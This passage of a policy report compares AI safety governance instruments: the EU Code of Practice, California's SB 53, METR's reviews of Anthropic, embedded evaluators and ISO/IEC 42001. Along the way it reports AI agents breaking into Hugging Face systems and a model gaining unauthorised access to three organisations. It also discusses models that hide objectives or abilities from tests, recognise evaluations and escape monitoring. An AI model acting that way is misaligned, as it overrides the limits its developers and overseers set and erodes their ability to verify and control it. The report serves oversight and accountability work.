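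The report then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities and a detailed checklist. Companies can use the checklist to prepare, and the AI Office can use it to decide what to ask them. The checklist does not amend the EU Code. Signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance, but it is uncertain whether this report counts as such guidance.

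### Incidents and records

Under Commitment 9, companies report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
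| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company must report an incident even if it only has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model was the cause. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

A near miss, which could have become a serious incident but did not, has no reporting deadline. It can still require a company to reassess its framework or update its Model Report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the law required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face but might not require reports of future incidents.

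Commitment 10 requires companies to keep records, some of them for at least ten years after release. It also requires them to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A researcher checking whether a company met Measure 4.1 may therefore have much less information than the AI Office.

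### Who has signed

In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta declined to sign, and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters, among METR's twelve companies with frameworks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
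| Signed all three chapters, not among METR's twelve | Mistral AI, IBM, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, WRITER |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Declined | Meta |
| Other developers not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA |

Seven of the twelve companies that METR found to have safety frameworks have signed the code's safety chapter. They include all the leading American developers except Meta. IBM and Mistral AI also signed, although neither had published a framework by December 2025.

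The Safety and Security chapter applies to fewer companies than the number of signatures suggests, because it covers only models with systemic risk and many of the smaller signatories probably have none. For them, signing mainly concerns transparency and copyright. Meta's refusal to sign matters more than these signatures, because the AI Office has to judge one of the largest developers without an agreed text.

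The signatories also belong to a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that aims to keep the application of the EU Code consistent. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed model safety, systemic risk management and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks the requests show that the AI Office now expects companies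 to be prepared. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the European Commission's questions to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission did not send the questions to some developers because it was already in close contact with them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

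The Commission was soon investigating two incidents, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

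In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Both incidents happened during testing, so the Act may not cover them. It exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers think this prevents the Commission from acting on these cases. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model, which would mean little if nothing before release counted. The exemption is also a weaker defence if the model was already on sale. Signatories of the EU Code have promised to manage risks throughout development, but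 the Commission's fines are for breaking the Act, so the promise does not settle whether the Act covers these incidents.

If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate a model itself or require specific changes. Breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to 3% of a company's annual turnover, or €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

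By early December, the Commission had not announced any fines or any finding that a developer had broken the safety rules. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

### Can the AI Office check what it is told?

Critics worry that the AI Office depends on what developers tell it about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties rest on "self-declarations". They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about, for example, the computing power they use and their test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

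The AI Act gives the AI Office the power to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). If a developer reports that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, the AI Office can check the claim by reading the tests, comparing them with an outside evaluator's results and trying the model itself. The OECD has no comparable powers over organisations that mislead it.

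Using these powers requires skilled staff. When the drafters finished the safety chapter in July 2025, they recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. They thought the Commission would have to pay more and hire faster to compete with Britain's AI Security Institute, which has hired experts from leading developers. Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams in the developers' offices.

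More staff would not solve every problem. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has to enforce definitions it has little power over. Developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing. An inspector could confirm every result in a Model Report and still have no agreed standard for deciding whether the remaining risk is too high.

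Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers disclose these choices without telling them what to choose. GovAI found a similar problem in companies' biology assessments, which use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It made nine recommendations, partly to make the assessments easier to compare. Both proposals would help the AI Office notice when one company accepts much more risk than another. The Office would then have to argue that the first company's criteria are not "appropriate", and a court might have to decide.

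### How the EU Code can change

The safety chapter sets no date for its revision. The AI Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating reviews, particularly as technical standards emerge. The drafters recommended a regular review, for example every two years, with input from independent experts and others but less work than the original nine-month process. On a two-year schedule, the first review would fall around July 2027. The drafters also wanted a procedure for emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases.

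Some requirements can become stricter without a revision of the EU Code. Signatories often have to use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that developers accept. If someone invents a better way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities, a company may have to adopt it. The AI Office can also publish guidance, as it has begun to do on outside evaluators.

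Other problems need an amendment. Guidance could draw attention to a fifth risk that became as serious as the four on the list, but only a revision could add it. A two-year cycle may be too slow, since Astra had already reached the top level of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale fourteen months after the EU Code came out.

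## Checking developers against their own frameworks

The EU Code gives every signatory the same text to follow. Under California's SB 53, each large developer still writes its own safety framework, but the state can now fine developers that don't follow theirs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only large companies need a framework. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a large company as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very capable model but little revenue must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it does not have to explain how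 it decides whether the model is dangerous.

A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

- drawing on national standards, international standards and good industry practice
- setting capability thresholds and testing whether a model has reached them
- choosing safeguards in light of the test results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
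- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- spotting and handling critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing catastrophic risks from its own use of its models

The developer only has to describe its approach, so it decides where to set the thresholds and how strong to make the safeguards. It could presumably write that it rarely uses third parties.

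California defines catastrophic risk more broadly than some developers do. Its definition covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count in California but fall below OpenAI's threshold. This gives a company a practical reason to write a separate document to comply with the law.

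A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the law does not define "material modification". Zhu adds that a justification explains why a framework changed but need not list what changed. A developer could publish the new version with a paragraph about lessons learned, and readers would have to find any removed commitments themselves.

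Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments whenever they release a new model, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The public cannot request these summaries. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the law does not specify what information about internal use the summaries should contain.

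### Who would notice a breach

Only California's Attorney General can bring a case. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework, publish a required document or report an incident, or if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the maximum EU fine is 3%. The total could be higher if a court counted several violations, but the law does not explain how to count them. For example, skipping the same promised test on five models might count as one violation or five.

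No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that developers are complying, because the law doesn't require inspections. The Attorney General depends largely on what companies publish and what their employees report. The law bans retaliation against employees who report a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on any investigation. However, these protections cover only staff whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that the company had skipped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. From January 2027, the state will publish annual reports on incidents and whistleblowing, but the information will be anonymised and combined.

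An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by a committee of the California Assembly. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them. The law firm Steptoe describes the result as narrower than the initial proposals, which also included a "kill switch" for some AI. SB 53 had a more ambitious predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 before convening experts to advise on a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). An Illinois bill, SB 315, has since revived the audit idea and would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

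### Why a vague promise is safer

Checking developers against their own frameworks can penalize those that make clearer promises. Suppose one developer writes that it will test every three months whether its models can help with biological weapons, and another writes that it will test for this "as appropriate". Both then go five months without testing. The first has broken its framework and risks a fine, while the second can argue that no test was appropriate yet.

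Some frameworks contain sentences that would be almost impossible to break. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially". The paper recommends replacing such sentences with conditions, such as which test results would make the company consult an expert. SB 53 gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against adding such conditions.

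The law limits how vague a framework can be. A framework must address all ten topics, and the Attorney General could argue that a few empty sentences do not describe an approach. Companies that have signed the EU Code also need measurable risk tiers. Because the fines are so small, the fear of bad publicity probably matters more than the money. Zhu's count of weakened commitments cannot show how much the law contributed, because companies had many possible reasons to weaken them, including competition.

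Anthropic found another way to limit its legal exposure, which was to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy but use a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. It can therefore be ambitious in the policy and cautious in the compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility.

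Amodei has a point, since a company that could be fined for every sentence of its main policy might remove the most useful ones. But the law was supposed to make voluntary promises enforceable, and this arrangement leaves the more ambitious ones voluntary. The Attorney General could still try to enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it fits SB 53's definition of a framework, documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, fairly well. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies whichever document they appear in.

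Changes to the compliance framework have also been hard to track. Zhu found that it went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that the three earlier texts were no longer on the portal where Anthropic had posted them. In the changelog, Anthropic lists individual changes and promises justifications within 30 days, as the law requires. But a reader without a saved copy of the old text can't check whether the list is complete.

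### What an outside review could look like

Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of review. A compliance review checks whether a company followed its framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the way the company carries it out would keep the risk low enough. A company that promises very little can easily pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

The paper discusses compliance reviews that companies commission voluntarily. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews. The paper sets out three packages, ranging from minimal to thorough.

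| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| What can they see? | How the company is organised | Also its internal reports, plus staff interviews | Also its daily operations and technical systems |
| How do they judge? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific checks | Against a full list of specific checks |
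| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What happens after a bad result? | No delays | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until key areas comply |
| How often? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of checking whether companies follow rules, but know little about frontier AI. In 2025, evaluation firms such as METR knew the models well but had never done a compliance review. The stronger packages therefore combine the two kinds of firm. People from METR and SaferAI, which might be hired for such work, helped write the paper, though the paper acknowledges that evaluation firms are small and lack experience with compliance reviews.

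Access determines which failures a reviewer can find. An organisation chart can show that someone is responsible for a filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons, but not whether the filter works. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. A reviewer limited to documents would probably have missed the gap too, but one who could inspect the technical systems might have found it.

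The list of specific checks is meant to deal with vague promises. A reviewer might turn "we test models regularly" into a requirement for a dated test report on every model released that year. But if the company decides what "regularly" means, it can choose something it already does. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers should at least name the commitments that were too unclear to check. Publishing a list of these commitments would embarrass a company for being vague, which SB 53 does not do.

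Reviewers can also reach the wrong conclusion. They may be lenient with a large client they want to keep, and employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or have a financial interest in the next release. Giving reviewers access also creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who found a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One.

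Checking one company could also help others. If a developer's framework allows exceptions when competitors are less careful, checks on those competitors would give the developer better evidence of what they are doing.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most developed outside reviews so far are closer to adequacy reviews than compliance reviews. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports arguing that its models pose little catastrophic risk, and METR reviews parts of the argument.

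On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight claims that make up an argument, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can keep hidden, that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour broadly, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

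Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, but its conclusions stayed the same.

METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it attributed this more to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These examples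 were withheld from the public, so readers cannot judge them for themselves.

This was less access than METR had a year earlier. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared other internal materials as well as drafts, and answered written and spoken questions.

METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether AI could automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and expected Anthropic to correct the public report. Finding the miscount required the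 underlying responses, so a reviewer with outside access could catch an error that readers of the original report could not.

The November reviews went deeper. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This kind of disagreement matters most for a safety framework, because a threshold has no effect until someone accepts that a model has crossed it.

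METR also published its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is respectable, because publishing the details might increase the risk that the study was meant to measure. METR was at least able to disclose the redactions and describe, in general terms, the important evidence it had to leave out. The public still has to trust METR's reading of evidence that, as METR admits, often had several plausible interpretations.

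### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who reads a finished report sees only what the company chose to put in it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators roughly the same access as employees, usually in the developer's offices. Evaluators could then examine the monitoring system, ask the engineer who maintains it why an alarm did not go off, and follow up on anything unexpected. Inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories.

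Two trials suggest that this can work. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. That visit was less satisfactory because the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

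Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, because developers keep changing their systems and a finding from March may be out of date by May. They recommend starting with three areas:

- **Monitoring:** whether the developer would notice an internal agent doing something harmful, and whether a person would follow up on the alert.
- **Permissions:** what the agents can reach, and whether they can get round the restrictions.
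- **Alignment:** whether models deceive people or cheat on tasks at any point from training onwards.

Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not a finding it merely disliked, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. Serious problems would go to the board. As the practice matures, they would also go to a government body if nobody fixed them.

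Companies have already adopted part of this. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reported that the team has six members, with company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic has given up its veto over what they publish. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November study, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. The new terms look better, but they won't be properly tested until METR has a finding that Anthropic strongly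 wants to withhold.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close ties to the people it evaluates, and because Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. However, its reviews have been more critical than one would expect from a captured evaluator. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access when it matters most, whereas a bank cannot tell its government supervisor to leave.

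Funding is another problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. ISEAL handles this problem by hiring the evaluator itself.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection, that it is too early to speak of "auditing" or "verifying" safety. Accountants can check a company's books because they agree on what counts as revenue. There is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to be proved wrong. Cotra worries that if evaluators have to rely on private judgement, the field will never develop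 real standards. On this view, the redactions in METR's November study did harm beyond hiding a few facts, because other researchers could not learn from how METR weighed those facts.

### A certificate with a full chain of checks

One AI scheme already has every layer that the FSC has. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and routines for managing its use or development of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers who audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. In January 2026 the British Standards Institution received accreditation in the UK to certify organisations under the scheme.

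A company seeking a certificate has to define which activities the management system covers, assess the risks, choose controls and assign responsibility for them. It also carries out internal audits, has senior managers review the results, and corrects problems. The certifier checks that the company has this system and uses it, then returns for regular follow-up audits. An AI developer that did all this would satisfy several of the governance criteria on which SaferAI gave most companies very low marks.

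The certificate is still weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The standard is meant for organisations of every kind, so a hospital that uses AI to read scans can hold the same certificate as a company that trains frontier models. The standard sets no capability thresholds and doesn't require testing whether a model can help with biological weapons. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and an auditor checks whether it applied them consistently. A developer could therefore judge a dangerous model acceptable, record the decision properly and keep its certificate.

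The auditors' background is another limitation. Homewood and colleagues note that specialist AI audit firms, which check compliance with standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, mostly deal with applications built on models, not with the frontier models themselves. Accreditation makes an auditor more likely to be competent at auditing a management system, but it does not qualify them to judge whether a model could help someone design a virus, because the standard does not cover that question.

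The scheme still has some use. A customer can learn from the certificate that someone is responsible for AI risks and that an outsider has checked the paperwork. The British accreditation came about two years after the first standard, which shows that the chain of certifiers and accreditors can be built quickly, but frontier safety still lacks a standard worth auditing against.

### Can tests rule out a hidden goal?

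Even with a perfect standard, an honest auditor might not be able to verify a developer's safety claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testing what a model does cannot establish that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model without one, so more tests of the same kind do not help.

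Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the model passes a set of tests that any harmless model would pass. If a model with a hidden objective would always pass too, the evaluator has learned nothing, and the chance is still 10%. If it would fail half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If it would fail nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 1%.

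The reliability of these tests therefore depends on how well models can hide things from evaluators, which is what evaluators know least about. Ten tests may also provide no more evidence than one if the model recognises all of them as tests. Anthropic's risk report lists this among its limitations, under the heading that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Seth and Sankarapu use SB 53 as one of their main cases. They think it relies on claims about catastrophic risk that outsiders could check only by looking inside a model, which California gives nobody the right to do. They somewhat overstate the law's weakness by writing that its drafters dropped civil penalties, which SB 53 in fact includes. The law also requires developers only to describe how they assess the risk of a hidden objective, not to prove that none exists. This may be a modest requirement, but developers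 can meet it.

As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is being deceptive. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare in real use. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe like this would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. Evaluators would also need access to the model's internals. Embedded evaluators might get it, but outsiders seldom had it under the 2024 and 2025 arrangements that the paper takes as its baseline.

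The best reply is that a safety case need only show that a model could not do much damage if it had a hidden goal, because it lacks the necessary abilities or because monitoring and restricted access would stop it. Behavioural tests are much better suited to checking abilities and safeguards than to ruling out hidden goals. Evaluators can watch an agent try to break out of a restricted environment, or give a monitor examples of sabotage and count how many it catches. Seth and Sankarapu themselves accept that tests can show that a capability is present and are often adequate for narrow, less severe risks.

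One weakness of the reply is that a model might also hide its abilities. Evaluators can make this harder, for instance by training the model on the task to draw out its abilities, but they cannot rule it out. An argument from limited ability also stops holding as models improve. METR relied on this argument in October when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, and two weeks later it thought that the same generation of models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

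## How the AI instruments differ from ISEAL and from one another

The AI instruments differ widely in what they give assessors to check a developer against. The table compares five of them with ISEAL's code. "Outside ratings" means METR's catalogue, SaferAI's scores and the Future of Life Institute's grades.

| | ISEAL Code | Seoul commitments | Outside ratings | OECD questionnaire | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
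|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for drafting | Public consultation; a balanced group decides | Outside advice on thresholds "as appropriate" | None | None | Company approves its own framework | None |
| Minimum content | The standard-setter's own aims, at least as strict as local law | Thresholds, safeguards and a plan for reaching a threshold | Criteria with no pass mark | An answer to every question | Measurable risk tiers, safeguards, four named risks | Ten topics |
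| Independent checking | Evaluator hired by ISEAL | None | Raters read public documents | Staff check completeness | AI Office, plus outside tests of models | None required |
| Public status | List of Code Compliant members | List of signatories | Scores and grades | List of organisations that reported | List of signatories | None |
| Sanctions | Suspension or withdrawal | None | Bad publicity | Removal from the list | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation |
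| Measurement of results | Members study their own effects | None | None | None | Monitoring and incident reports | Incident reports |
| Revision | Review every four years | No date set | When the raters choose | Second version after 15 months | No date set | By the legislature |

ISEAL has detailed rules on drafting standards and very few on their content, whereas the EU Code specifies a framework's contents at length but does not require a company to consult anyone about them.

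### A developer deletes its promise to pause

Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to stop training any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until adequate safeguards are in place. A new model is close to having that ability, the safeguards are late, and a competitor is about to release a similar model. The developer deletes the promise and continues training.

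ISEAL has no AI developers among its members. If one joined and ISEAL treated its safety framework as a standard, the developer would have to consult the public and let a balanced group decide whether to drop the promise. A competitor's progress would not count as grounds for an urgent change. If the developer deleted the promise without following this procedure, somebody would probably complain, and ISEAL could suspend the developer within weeks, as it did the Sustainable Eel Group. If the developer followed the procedure and the group agreed, it could drop the promise and stay Code Compliant, and ISEAL would take no position on whether the developer ought to pause.

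A Seoul signatory would have to explain the change publicly. It has also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are intolerable, so continuing might break that commitment, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether it does. Journalists and campaigners would be the ones to notice, and the company would get some bad press.

The raters would notice when they next read the framework, perhaps months later. METR would count one fewer company with conditions for halting development. SaferAI's 65 criteria are worth about 1.5 percentage points each on average, so losing full marks on one would barely change the company's score.

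To satisfy the OECD, the developer would only have to describe its new policy truthfully in its next annual report. OECD staff would have no reason to notice the change.

Under the EU Code, the developer would have to explain the change in a changelog and send the AI Office the new version. Editing its framework would not remove its separate commitment to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The AI Office could ask how the developer now decides which risks are acceptable. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the AI Act, which is harder when developers write their own criteria. The public might see only a summary of the new framework.

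California's SB 53 makes a promise enforceable only while it remains in the developer's framework. If the developer kept training while the promise was still there, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. If it deleted the promise before continuing, it would have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, and could presumably train the model in the meantime.

Anthropic's deletion in February 2026 was easy to notice because the company announced it. Semafor reported that a board member defended the new policy as more flexible than binding the company in advance. Other deletions in the same revision got less attention. GovAI points out that the policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks without giving a reason. Anthropic may have decided that these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but as a signatory of the EU Code, it still has to assess them.

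Making promises harder to delete could also backfire. According to GovAI, instead of deleting its promise, Anthropic could have kept it and either paused or used its exception for careless competitors. The exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk, whether or not that was true. A rule that made promises harder to delete but no easier to keep would push companies toward making such arguments.

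### Developers write rules for themselves

ISEAL's rules fit this example awkwardly because they were designed to govern how bodies such as the FSC write rules for other organisations, in the FSC's case forest companies, whereas a developer writes rules for itself. A forest company does the same in its management plan, which sets out how it will look after its own land. The FSC's standard specifies what the plan must cover, and a certifier checks the plan, but nobody expects the company to hold a worldwide consultation on it.

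| Layer | Forestry | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for rule-makers | ISEAL's code | A few provisions in the AI Act on who helps draft the EU Code |
| Rules for companies | The FSC's forest standard | The EU Code, SB 53 |
| A company's rules for itself | Forest management plan | Safety framework |

A common requirement on safety frameworks therefore resembles the FSC's forest standard more than ISEAL's code. ISEAL can leave the content of standards to its members because their job is to write standards, and the forest companies that have to comply cannot change that content on their own. If a government applied ISEAL's rules to safety frameworks and did nothing else, companies might document their consultations well but still make weak promises.

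An AI version of ISEAL would also have trouble finding members. SaferAI and METR write criteria for developers, but no developer has to meet them. Most of the organisations whose rules bind developers are governments, which are unlikely to let a membership association suspend them.

Safety frameworks arguably already work as private standards. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had hoped its policy and others like it would become "voluntary industry standards" or inform laws. Both happened to some extent. A forest company's management plan rarely has that much influence on how others manage their forests. The public also bears much of the risk from a dangerous model, so outsiders have a reasonable claim to be heard when a company decides how much risk to accept.

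Whether a framework counts as a standard depends partly on the definition. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi based on 50 interviews with experts on AI standards, discusses two definitions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. No company framework meets that definition. The political scientists Büthe and Mattli's broader definition covers rules by which expert bodies prescribe, in law or in practice, how good a product or procedure must be. Anthropic's 2023 policy comes closer to meeting this definition, at least for the companies that modelled their own frameworks on it.

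As the reply says, one developer's framework can influence another's, but has no authority over it. When the FSC removes a rule, every company it certifies can stop following it, whereas OpenAI's framework stayed the same when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, even if OpenAI later found it easier to loosen its framework. This weakens the case for having a balanced committee set each developer's thresholds. There is still a decent case for borrowing ISEAL's approach to revisions, which doesn't require agreement on what the thresholds should be. A developer could announce in advance that it planned to weaken a commitment, publish a redline, and answer objections before the change took effect.

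### Few firms, no premium and no record of disasters

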